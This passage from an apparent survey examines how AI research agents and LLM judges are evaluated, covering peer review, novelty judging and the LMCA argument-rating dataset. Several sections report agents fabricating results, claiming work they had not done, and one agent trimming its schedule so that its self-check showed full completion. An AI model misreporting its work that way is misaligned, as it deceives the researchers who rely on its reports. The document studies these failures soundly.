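Nguyen and Africa knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they might have marked down an approach for differing from theirs. They also coauthored the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence.

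Bias probably didn't decide either case, because other people can check the main criticisms. For example, six failed signals don't rule out a seventh, and a reader can see this without favoring a rival method. The agent's own reviewer, which had no solution to defend, made the same objection.

A bigger gap is that nobody gave a human researcher the same question, budget and six days for comparison. The original research took months, and a capable PhD student might also have written a paper in a week and had it rejected. The agents had to submit something, while a person with no good result could have waited. Two empirical papers in machine learning also can't show how agents would do in other fields.

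A shadow evaluation of a conceptual question would need, for example, a philosopher with an unpublished account of fairness who is willing to grade a competing one. Bias would be harder to rule out in this case, because a philosopher who has spent months defending one account has already looked for reasons to reject the others. Evaluators could reduce this bias by asking two philosophers who disagree to grade the same answer and giving most weight to the objections both accept.

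### Blind reviewers and AI reviewers

Blind peer review avoids this bias, though reviewers often disagree. Sakana AI submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. According to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), it was the first fully AI-written paper to pass formal academic review. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so one success in three was not a strong result.

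Kirgis and colleagues also point out that a developer can generate papers cheaply, submit dozens and report only the acceptances. Sakana's result is more informative than such a report because readers know how many papers Sakana submitted.

LLM reviewers can grade far more papers than human experts can. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 open-ended tasks from machine-learning workshops and had two models score the agents' work against written rubrics. When ten experts reviewed some of the same outputs, they agreed with the LLM judges about as well as they agreed with each other. But in about 80% of cases, the coding agent had produced fabricated or invalid experimental results. Those agents ran on early 2025 models, so the percentage is out of date. The judges also gave the models' ideas similar average overall scores, from 7.7 to 8.1 out of 10, and the lowest score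 went to a model far smaller than the others.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how reviews change when reviewers can see more than the paper. Three agents wrote 117 papers across 13 areas of computer science. An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, between its averages for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) human papers at ICLR 2025. This is weak evidence of the papers' quality, because the AI reviewer's averages for the two human groups were only 0.25 points apart, while human reviewers' averages were 1.52 points apart. That comparison favours the human reviewers, however, because their scores helped decide which papers were accepted.

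Scores fell when AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs. Zhang and colleagues then checked all 117 papers by hand and found reported results that did not match the recorded outputs in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. They judged that none of the papers was good enough for a leading conference.

A conceptual paper has no logs to check it against. The closest equivalent is to apply the paper's definition to its examples and check whether the results match those stated in the paper. A reviewer who reads only the text may not bother to do this.

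### Agreeing on the conditions in advance

Another way to grade open-ended work is to have an expert state beforehand what a good answer must achieve. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers and list the conditions for success. The agents received these conditions along with the original paper, code and data. About half the projects were exploratory, such as finding where a plasma theory stops predicting simulation results correctly.

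Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met every condition. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, often because the agents reported numbers that contradicted the logs or claimed work they had not done. Kirgis and colleagues had found no such misreporting in their two final papers.

The standard was strict enough that a missing file could fail a paper, and 128 of the 135 had inadequate files or records. But 83 also missed the scientific targets. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that the agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58. In one case, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule and then checked its progress against that schedule, so the check reported 41 out of 41 as complete.

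GPT-6 Astra both graded the papers and ranked as the best agent, so its score may be too generous. The method also depends on stating in advance what success requires. For a conceptual question, an expert could list disputed cases that a definition should decide, but a very good answer might show that the list was based on a confusion.

### A society of agents

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, November 2026) describes open-ended research on a much larger scale. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 human-run laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and founded a journal. People chose the topics and set the budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

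Two Gemini models compared 202 of the studies with similar human preprints, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty. Their overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured procedure for replicating results. There is also reason to distrust such ratings, because all 21 text-only AI judges tested in the study failed a simple check involving text with scrambled words.

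The difference was much larger in a comparison of work on continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without erasing old ones. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a phenomenon or a way of setting up the problem, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 studies. The comparison is unfair to the agents, because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences and the agents' studies had not been through a similar selection. Selection may explain only part of the gap, but these figures can't show how much.

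The agents' journal showed why reviewers need to run the code. Referees that read only the text spotted the problem in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions, because these disclosed the limitation. When an editor turned 156 major criticisms into programs and ran them on the data, 77, or about half, overturned the main conclusion of the paper being criticized. Reading the criticisms was not enough to tell which ones would.

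Interpretation was the agents' weakest point. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was none, much as the TabPFN agent had done. This mistake can't be found by running the code, because the numbers are correct but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

### Where the outcome is measurable

Agents do much better when they can see a score for their progress. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight machine-learning tasks, such as selecting training data, each with a fast and reliable measure of success. The model being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate agent wrote and ran all the code for both models and human experts, so programming skill made no difference.

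The main result is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a given score on a chip and the model reaches the same score in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model with the best human attempt on each task. They recruited 24 experts in all, but some tasks may have had only two, so the best attempt was not always the best of 24.

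Most of the successful work combined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions, and it found none with a genuinely new component. It found none among the human submissions either, so a lack of invention doesn't distinguish agents from people on these tasks. The best experts were more careful about chance than Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation.

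TasteVal supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can find one worth solving. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) examined this ability in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Is the gap growing?

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan expect fast progress wherever a program can verify success, but regard open-ended research as an unresolved bottleneck. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

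The best evidence of a gap comes from Opus 4.8, which took both kinds of test. Its TasteVal multiplier was 0.84, statistically indistinguishable from that of the best experts, but both of its shadow papers were rejected. The comparison is imperfect because the TasteVal experts worked under the same limits as the model, while the shadow papers had to meet the standard of a leading conference.

There is less evidence that the gap is growing. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the measure of success on four tasks and tested an older and a newer model. The multiplier fell by roughly half for both, from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5 and from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0, so the newer model depended on the score about as much as the older one. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The hidden score was also still used to judge the results, and conceptual questions have no such score.

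Newer models also do better at open-ended work. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 passed the integrity check on none of its 15 papers and Opus 5.5 passed on four. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six and GPT-6 Astra on eleven. The share of the scientists' other conditions that the papers met rose from 67% with Opus 5 to 80% with Opus 5.5, and from 75% with Sol to 84% with Astra. The two shadow papers that were scored both came from the older Opus 4.8, so their scores may already understate what agents can do.

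Better scaffolds might also help, since it seems that software could keep track of a deadline or a page limit. Kirgis et al. surveyed colleagues, two-thirds of whom thought that the scaffold might explain a failure. The team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their scaffold, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples and did not fix the main problems. More time alone doesn't seem to help, as Lee et al. found no sign that an agent did better on the projects where it worked longer.

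Training could make a larger difference if developers had a reliable judge of research to train against. The shadow evaluations don't establish that their AI reviewer is such a judge. It rejected every draft that the human experts would have rejected, but all the drafts were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

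## Can language models judge whether an idea is new?

A system that generates research ideas can produce thousands of them, and novelty is one of the main qualities its developers look for when deciding which to keep. Checking novelty by hand means searching the literature for every idea. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) call this laborious, subjective and impractical at scale in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*. Developers therefore often use an LLM judge, both to filter the system's ideas and to show that the system beats its rivals.

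*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 idea-generating systems in December 2026. Each system ran on five different models and wrote five ideas in each of 38 areas of AI research, for up to 10,450 ideas in total. Two LLM judges, rather than human experts, scored the ideas. At ten minutes per idea, one expert would need more than 1,700 hours to read them all once.

A judge can score one idea at a time or compare two. Scoring a single idea requires the judge to decide how new an idea must be to count as new, and LLMs seem to avoid firm judgments here. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports that six LLMs avoided both ends of a five-point novelty scale, even though the reasons LLMs write for their scores closely resemble human reasoning. Comparing two ideas removes the need for a threshold, but the answer may depend on which idea comes first, so careful evaluators ask in both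 orders. The winner may also be unoriginal if the other idea is even less original.

### A small change to the prompt

Testing a judge of novelty requires ideas whose novelty is already known. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, found some in the reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They had Claude Opus 4.6 extract the passages in which reviewers called a contribution original or unoriginal. A PhD student checked 50 of these and agreed with the model on 47. The researchers kept 154 accepted papers with ratings in the top tenth of their area, whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed, and 145 rejected papers with the opposite profile. These were the extremes, so telling the two groups apart should have been fairly easy.

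In practice, such judges mostly score ideas from AI systems, so Sternlicht and colleagues added 154 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model only the name of a research area and an instruction to propose something novel. One of its proposals was "Spectrum Learning", a "unified framework" that treats supervision (how much a model learns from labelled examples) as a continuous spectrum.

No reviewer had assessed the AI-generated ideas, so Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each was less novel than the highly praised human paper they paired it with. To check this, they gave 30 pairs, including 25 that the best LLM judge had got wrong, to a computer science professor who didn't know which ideas came from the model. The professor chose the human idea every time and considered none of the AI ideas novel, dismissing Spectrum Learning as a vague combination of standard techniques. One person's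 view of 30 pairs can't confirm every label, but the check focused on the cases where the assumption was most likely to fail.

The six judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In the standard version of the test, a judge received a detailed definition of novelty, reasoned at length and had no access to the literature. It compared each pair six times, three in each order, and the majority verdict was used. Sternlicht and colleagues then changed one thing at a time, such as the prompt, the amount of reasoning or the format of the ideas.

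The prompt mattered most. For three of the judges, the table gives the percentage of pairs in which each preferred the human idea to the AI one, with a tie counting as half.

| What the prompt asked | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which idea is more novel, given a detailed definition? | 57.1 | 88.0 | 80.5 |
| Reviewers judged one idea novel and the other not. Which was novel? | 66.2 | 100.0 | 94.8 |
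| Reviewers judged one idea more novel than the other. Which? | 44.2 | 86.7 | 62.7 |
| Which idea is novel? | 44.5 | 86.0 | 45.8 |

The second and fourth prompts differ mainly in whether they mention reviewers. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs between the two prompts, and its accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points with ties counted as failures. Only about a tenth of its answers to the fourth prompt were ties, so most of the changes were complete reversals.

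This result doesn't depend on the assumption about AI-written ideas. If a judge prefers idea A under one prompt and idea B under another, at least one verdict is wrong, even if the ideas are equally novel. An evaluator can therefore count contradictions without knowing the correct answers, so this is one of the few tests that would also work on conceptual questions. However, passing it would not show that a judge is accurate, because a judge that always chose the longer text would never contradict itself.

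An idea can be novel without reviewers having noticed, but that doesn't explain the instability across prompts. The second and third prompts are both about what reviewers thought, and an idea they judged novel is also more novel than one they judged not novel. GPT-5.4 still did 32 points worse on the third. Differences in writing style don't explain the instability either. When Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism, the gap between GPT-5.4's results on the second and fourth prompts grew.

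The second prompt improved all six judges, and with it Opus 4.6 got every pair right, so models can sometimes tell these ideas apart very well. But Sternlicht and colleagues could identify it as the best prompt only because they had labels for the AI ideas, since on pairs of human papers it was hardly better than the standard prompt. Results on human papers also poorly predicted which judge would be steadier. Between the second prompt and the fourth, Opus 4.6 dropped 21 points on human papers and GPT-5.4 only about 7, yet GPT-5.4 was the one whose score collapsed on AI ideas.

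This instability can change which system a judge prefers. When Sonnet 4.5 compared ideas from Sonnet 4.5 with ideas from the stronger Opus 4.5, it preferred the Opus idea in 38.3% of pairs under the standard prompt and 66.9% under the second prompt. A developer could honestly report very different results for the same ideas, depending on the prompt.

### More reasoning and more reading

Longer reasoning helped surprisingly little. Reducing it from high to low cost the judges at most 7 points, and some of them improved.

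Providing related work did not help much either. Sternlicht and colleagues supplied five abstracts with each idea, but the largest significant gain was 16 points, and several judges did not improve. They then read ten cases in which the abstracts had changed GPT-5.4's verdict from correct to wrong. In some, the model matched each part of a new idea to a different paper and rejected the whole as "a fairly direct synthesis", although the reviewers had praised the combination. In others, it had first described an AI idea as a mixture of familiar parts, but then labelled it novel because none of the five papers contained the entire mixture. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it defined novelty in relation to the papers provided.

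Better search doesn't seem to solve the problem. Sternlicht and colleagues gave the newer GPT-5.6 Sol unlimited web searches and its highest reasoning setting. It cost ten times as much, but did no better than GPT-5.4 with five abstracts and worse than Opus 4.6. They also tested two systems built to judge novelty, including one by Shahid and colleagues that searches for papers, ranks them and then decides whether the idea is new. Both did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

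### When experts prefer the other question

Sternlicht and colleagues asked judges about whole ideas. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, used research questions, which are simpler and don't specify a method. Their dataset, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions that LLMs reconstructed from 746 recent computer science papers. Human checkers sampled 50 of the questions and confirmed that the papers addressed all of them.

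Six models read the earlier work behind each paper and wrote five questions of their own. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 for originality, for how well it addressed a gap in the literature, and for non-obviousness. They gave the models' best questions high scores, but often gave the authors' questions the same score. When the judges saw all the questions together, they broke many of these ties in favour of the models. Both judges then found GPT-5.5's best question less obvious than the authors' in 49.1% of cases, up from 27.2%.

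Taking the best of five questions gives the models an advantage over authors with one question each, so a high win rate alone doesn't show that the judges were wrong. Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore asked two experts to judge which question was less obvious in 50 of the same pairs. The experts didn't know which question came from the model.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
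|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the pairs and with the LLM judges on 22% to 40%. Part of this gap may come from how the questions were chosen. If the LLM judges' own scores determined which of the five was "best", those judges were bound to rate it highly. But this can't explain why both experts preferred the authors' questions.

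The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions looked like research gaps but were narrow and too close to a particular background paper. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the LLM judges specifically about this, the judges reversed their earlier preference and rated the authors' question as less tied to its sources in 82% and 90% of the pairs. The judges could apparently detect the weakness but didn't count it against novelty.

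Asking about narrowness corrected the judges' overall preference, but it did little to identify which questions an expert would like. Sinhahajari and colleagues argue that the ratings of narrowness track the experts' opinions closely, because they matched the first expert's choices in 72% and 76% of the pairs. However, two judges who favoured the authors that often would agree in about 66% and 71% of pairs even if their choices were otherwise unrelated. For the second expert, the match was slightly below what chance would produce.

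Newer judges may be better. Three experts scored 72 of the ideas in the *InsightPro* study on six qualities, including two kinds of novelty. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.57 between the experts themselves. Smaller models did worse, with correlations as low as 0.43. Astra matched the experts much more closely than Bao and colleagues' judges matched scientists, although the tasks differed. But a correlation doesn't show whether a judge scores AI ideas too high overall. All 72 ideas also came from AI systems running on Astra itself, so the comparison doesn't test for the preference for AI over human work that RQ-Bench found.

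Liu, Yang and colleagues also found that a longer description made the same idea look newer. They expanded short summaries into detailed plans while keeping the central idea fixed. For their strongest system, Astra's score for novelty relative to the literature rose from 59.9 to 63.1 out of 100, and Opus 5.5's rose from 57.4 to 59.5. The researchers suggest that details make the differences from earlier work easier to see. That may be right, but padding a proposal might also raise its score.

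### Abstracts that claim to be new

An author can also announce that the work is new. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, examined 99,245 journal articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment in 2021. ChatGPT models had scored each article from 1 to 4 based on its title and abstract. Kousha and Thelwall compiled 282 three-word phrases that signal a claim of novelty, such as "a novel approach" and "the first evidence", and found at least one in 17.5% of the abstracts.

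Abstracts with those phrases had higher average scores in all four broad subject groups, by 0.08 to 0.11 points. The difference was mostly in originality. In health and life sciences, they scored 0.116 points higher for originality but only 0.002 higher for rigour.

This doesn't establish that the phrases raised the scores. Researchers who have done something new are more likely to say so, and ChatGPT's scores may reflect the work they described. Longer abstracts also have more room for such a phrase, and ChatGPT may score them higher for other reasons. Comparing ChatGPT with human experts doesn't resolve this, because the experts' scores for individual articles had been deleted. Kousha and Thelwall had only the average for each department, so they couldn't tell whether experts also gave higher scores to articles with these phrases.

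To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to change it without changing the research, as Eriksson did by adding an irrelevant equation. Kousha and Thelwall describe several small experiments of this kind. In one, researchers used LLMs to rewrite 120 machine-learning papers to make their claims of novelty sound bolder or more cautious. Five LLM reviewers generally scored the bolder versions higher and the cautious ones lower, though the size of the effect varied by model. So wording can affect scores, at least in machine learning, but we don't know how much of the difference across the 99,245 articles it explains.

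A judge that sees only an abstract has some reason to believe a human author who claims to be first, since a false claim could embarrass the author later. An AI assistant does not face that risk. If developers also use the judge's scores to select or train systems, the systems may learn to make the claim whether or not it is true.

### Asking for reasons with sources

A researcher can ask for an assessment with evidence to check, instead of a verdict. *ScholarEval* (Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produces such an assessment in two parts. To assess *soundness*, the system lists the methods in a proposal, searches for papers that used similar ones, and summarises whether those methods worked. To assess *contribution*, it identifies the ways the proposal might be new, such as in its data or conceptual framework, and compares it with related papers on each one.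 It then writes a review with citations and suggestions.

Moussa and colleagues tested ScholarEval on 117 research ideas taken from papers in AI, neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology. Reviewers of those papers had raised 1,076 points about the underlying ideas, and an LLM judge scored from 1 to 5 how well ScholarEval's reviews covered those points. The best version of ScholarEval averaged 2.77, compared with 2.28 for OpenAI's Deep Research, a general system for searching and summarising the web. All of that version's references led to real papers, while at least 13.9% of those from Claude Sonnet 4 without a search tool did not.

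In a blind study, 18 experts submitted their own ideas and completed 46 evaluations. They rated ScholarEval's feedback more useful than Deep Research's (7.8 versus 6.6) and found more citations in it that they would use (2.7 versus 1.1 per review).

At a coverage score of 2.77, the system's reviews still miss a lot, and the score doesn't penalise false objections. The test also used human ideas in place of AI ones, because collecting detailed expert reviews of AI ideas would have cost too much. Sternlicht and colleagues' results make that substitution risky. Moussa and colleagues acknowledge that the system may also underrate a method that nobody has tried.

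ScholarEval does give reasons that a researcher can check. If a review claims that the same method already failed in a 2019 paper, the researcher can read the paper. Claims about conceptual work are harder to check this way. A search can show whether a laboratory technique succeeded elsewhere, but there may be no comparable record of whether a definition of fairness worked.

### A clarifying idea need not be new

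None of these tests measured whether an idea made a question clearer. *Measuring LLM Novelty as the Frontier of Original and High-Quality Output* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers originality and quality together because original output may be poor. Even that may not be enough for conceptual work, since a useful contribution doesn't have to be original.

Whether an idea is new depends on what other people have already written, but even an old idea can clarify something for a person who is confused about it. Since the 1970s, political scientists who study approval voting have used essentially the same definition of an honest vote as the one proposed for Alice's ballot, so a good judge of novelty should reject it. The definition would still help a researcher who had been arguing about Alice without noticing that "honest" needed one.

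The judge could easily reach the opposite verdict on the formula *U* = *aC* + *bI* + *cT* and call it new, because a search might find no earlier paper that defines understanding as this particular sum. That verdict might even be correct, but the formula would still not answer any question about understanding.

Judges that match an idea's parts against earlier papers could also undervalue a good conceptual contribution. Carnap's account of confirmation used only familiar ideas from probability, and its value lay in separating two meanings of "confirm". A judge that looked up each part separately might dismiss the account as a direct synthesis, as GPT-5.4 did with ideas that reviewers had praised.

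A judge of conceptual work would therefore have to start with the confusion that the proposal is meant to resolve. In Carnap's case, it would need to know that two plausible principles led to an absurd conclusion. It could then check whether the proposal identifies the step that fails, and whether it still addresses the original question rather than an easier one. A description of the proposal alone doesn't contain enough information to check either.

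Some of this can be tested without an answer key. An evaluator could give several LLMs a definition and a list of disputed cases, and ask each model to apply the definition and show its steps. Given the definition of an honest vote, the models should all reach the same verdict on each of Alice's possible ballots. To apply *U*, they would have to invent measurements and weights, which the evaluator could see in their steps. Disagreement would suggest a problem with the definition, but agreement wouldn't prove it right, since people can apply a bad definition consistently too.

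The evaluator could also test a judge by deliberately damaging a good contribution. For example, the evaluator could rewrite Carnap's account at the same length and with the same technical terms, but merge the two meanings of "confirm" that Carnap separated. A judge that gives both versions the same score is responding to the vocabulary. The evaluator doesn't need a panel of experts to say which version is worse, because the evaluator made it worse. This tests only whether a judge notices that a known distinction is missing, which is easier than recognising a valuable new one. The judge may also remember the original if it is famous, so obscure or unpublished examples would be better.

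## Can arguments be graded when the conclusions cannot?

Utilitarianism is roughly the view that people should do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall. Philosophers have disagreed about it for centuries, so nobody can mark an AI system's verdict on it right or wrong. But suppose someone defends utilitarianism in an essay, and a critic objects that the theory breaks down when the amount of wellbeing is infinite. If the essay was explicitly limited to finite cases, the objection is nearly irrelevant, and both utilitarians and their opponents can see that.

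Cooper and colleagues built their dataset on the idea that an argument about a conceptual question is easier to evaluate than the conclusion it bears on, especially if the judge can see what the argument responds to. Sometimes it also helps to score separately how central an objection is and how hard it is to dispute. For example, an objection to utilitarianism based on the trolley problem, in which saving five people means killing one, attacks the core of the theory but always relies on people's intuitions. An objection about infinity is less central but harder to dispute.

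They admit that this is hard to justify in theory, and point instead to how philosophy works in practice. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but opposing sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments.

Cooper and colleagues also assume that evaluating arguments helps people reach better conclusions because, as they correctly note, people usually reach philosophical conclusions by considering arguments. The proposal to supervise AI systems by having them debate each other relies on the same assumption. However, someone could grade twenty arguments about utilitarianism accurately and still not know how to weigh them against each other.

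### Positions, critiques and scores

The dataset is called LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. Each item has a *position*, a *critique* that argues against it, and ratings of the critique by one or more experts. A position may be a single claim or a long essay. The version Cooper and colleagues described in September 2025 had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on subjects such as ethics, philosophy of mind, politics, decision theory and AI safety. The positions came from books, blogs, students' coursework and other sources.

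Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Cooper and colleagues generated many more, had their best LLM judges rate them, and picked from those that the judges rated highly or disagreed on. An LLM judge is therefore likely to get many of the 478 wrong.

By August 2026 LMCA had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. The 2025 results below come from the smaller version.

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

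| Dimension | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position collapses if the claims under attack are false |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | Everything in the critique is true |
| Clarity | A careful reader can tell exactly what the critique means |
| Dead weight | Nothing in the critique contributes to an argument |
| Single issue | The critique makes only one independent point |
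| Overall | The critique refutes the position and has no serious faults |

The rubric defines centrality numerically. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting X lowers this to 50%, a third less, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3.

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes, and raters start from this product when they choose an overall score. The product also varies less between raters than centrality or strength does. When four people rated the objection about Alice's ballot, one gave it 0.34 for centrality and 0.94 for strength, while another gave it 0.50 and 0.67. The products are 0.32 and 0.34. The raters had divided the same judgment differently between centrality and strength, depending on what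 they thought the objection was attacking.

Under the rules, an appeal to authority, such as "most philosophers reject dualism", adds nothing to an objection's strength, and neither does a general complaint that the position fails to justify its claims. Raters must also score each objection as if they had never thought of any themselves. An old objection can therefore get full marks, unlike in the tests of novelty in the previous section.

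Short items take about 5 to 15 minutes each. Raters cannot see the source of the critique. When two raters differ widely, they discuss the item, and either may add a new rating if the other has pointed out something they missed. The dataset also keeps the original rating.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that purely factual statements cannot imply a moral conclusion, or that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". One of the positions in LMCA offers this counterexample: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The premises seem to be facts about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, and the conclusion follows from them.

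According to one critique, the argument fails because its first premise already contains an "ought". But the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept it. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05.

Another critique concerns the second premise. For the argument to work, "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true" has to include the claim that whenever she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, so the premises already contain an "ought". The same experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

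Claude Opus 4 gave the worthless critique 0.9 overall and full marks for correctness. It recognized that the first premise describes a belief, but concluded that the belief's content "smuggles in" a moral claim. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion with little reasoning. Prompts with worked examples made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

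Both critiques claim to have found a hidden "ought", so a judge that only recognised this familiar kind of objection would rate both highly. To tell them apart, a judge has to check which premise makes a moral claim, but doesn't have to decide whether an "ought" can ever follow from an "is".

The high scores are more open to dispute than the low ones. A defender of the argument could reply that the second premise is not a moral statement in itself, because it would make no moral claim if Aunt Dahlia had beliefs only about cookery. Philosophers could debate that reply at length, but it is hard to see how anyone could defend the first critique.

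### Scoring a judge by its rankings

To measure how well a model judges critiques, Cooper and colleagues compare its overall scores with an expert's. Their main measure in 2025 was the *weighted pairwise ranking error*. Take two critiques of the same position, and suppose the expert gave them scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, with *r*₁ higher. The model's error on this pair is

- 0 if it also scores the first critique higher,
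- (*r*₁ − *r*₂)/2 if it scores them equally,
- *r*₁ − *r*₂ if it scores the second critique higher.

The errors are averaged over all pairs for a position, then over positions. If an expert scores two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, a model that ranks them in the opposite order has an error of only 0.02, which makes sense because the expert could easily have done the same.

Suppose there is also a third critique, which the expert scored at 0.95. The model gives 0.80 to the critique that the expert scored at 0.45, 0.50 to the one at 0.43, and 0.60 to the one at 0.95. It ranks the 0.45 critique above the 0.95 one, which adds the difference between their expert scores, 0.50, to its error. It ranks the other two pairs correctly, so its average error over the three pairs for this position is 0.50/3, or about 0.17.

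This measure ignores how high the scores are. Opus 4's score of 0.9 for the worthless critique would not count against it if it gave the good one 0.95. The measure suits a researcher who wants to pick the best of several objections, but not one who wants to know whether any of them is good. Cooper and colleagues ignored the level of the scores because, on ordinary mean squared error, only a few of the best models beat the strategy of giving every critique the dataset's average score, a little over 0.3.

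In 2025 GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random scores. More capable models generally had lower errors. Longer reasoning made little difference, and it slightly raised Claude Sonnet 4's error, from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that models learn to reason mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. It may carry over better now, since *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a small test in which reasoning reduced the error of the newer Opus 4.8 from 0.065 to 0.050.

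### How closely the raters agree

These scores depend on the quality of the underlying ratings. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the next most active rater, Caspar Oesterheld, rated 211. The table compares three other raters' ratings with Cooper's first ratings, using a measure that also accounts for the separate dimensions. Lower numbers mean closer agreement, and the last column gives GPT-5's result on the same critiques.

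| Other rater | Critiques in common | Distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The people were closer to Cooper than the best model was, but not by a huge margin. Cooper and colleagues concluded that top models were already approaching expert performance.

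They also ran a more intensive check on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23, initially without seeing one another's scores. The raters then spent seven to eight hours over two meetings discussing their scores, under instructions not to change one merely because others disagreed. Their average distances from the final group average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's average distance was 0.169.

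The figures from before the discussion are more informative. Reviewers of NIH grants also agreed much better after discussion, but separate panels did not agree with one another. The final average also includes each rater's own final score, which makes the raters look closer to it than an outsider would. The comparisons in the table don't have this problem.

By the end of the meetings, the raters' scores were within 0.3 of each other on nearly all the critiques they had disagreed on. Three large disagreements remained. In one of these, the raters found each other's interpretations of the text implausible.

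Another concerned the claim that poverty does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can. The critique compares somebody born without legs with somebody whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it would be odd to call only the first free to walk. Overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on how compelling the rater found the comparison.

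The last was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because the raters disagreed about whether anyone making such a proposal would already have taken this objection into account.

Differences of interpretation caused more trouble than differences of philosophical opinion. In one case the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was, although they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct. The thesis predicts this result, but it is a single case. A fuller test would have the same people rate the conclusions too, and compare how much they agreed about the conclusions with how much they agreed about the strength of the critiques.

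Judging an argument sometimes requires judging its conclusion. If a position depends on the existence of God and the critique simply denies that God exists, the rater has to take a side. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this and think their approach can reduce subjectivity substantially but not eliminate it.

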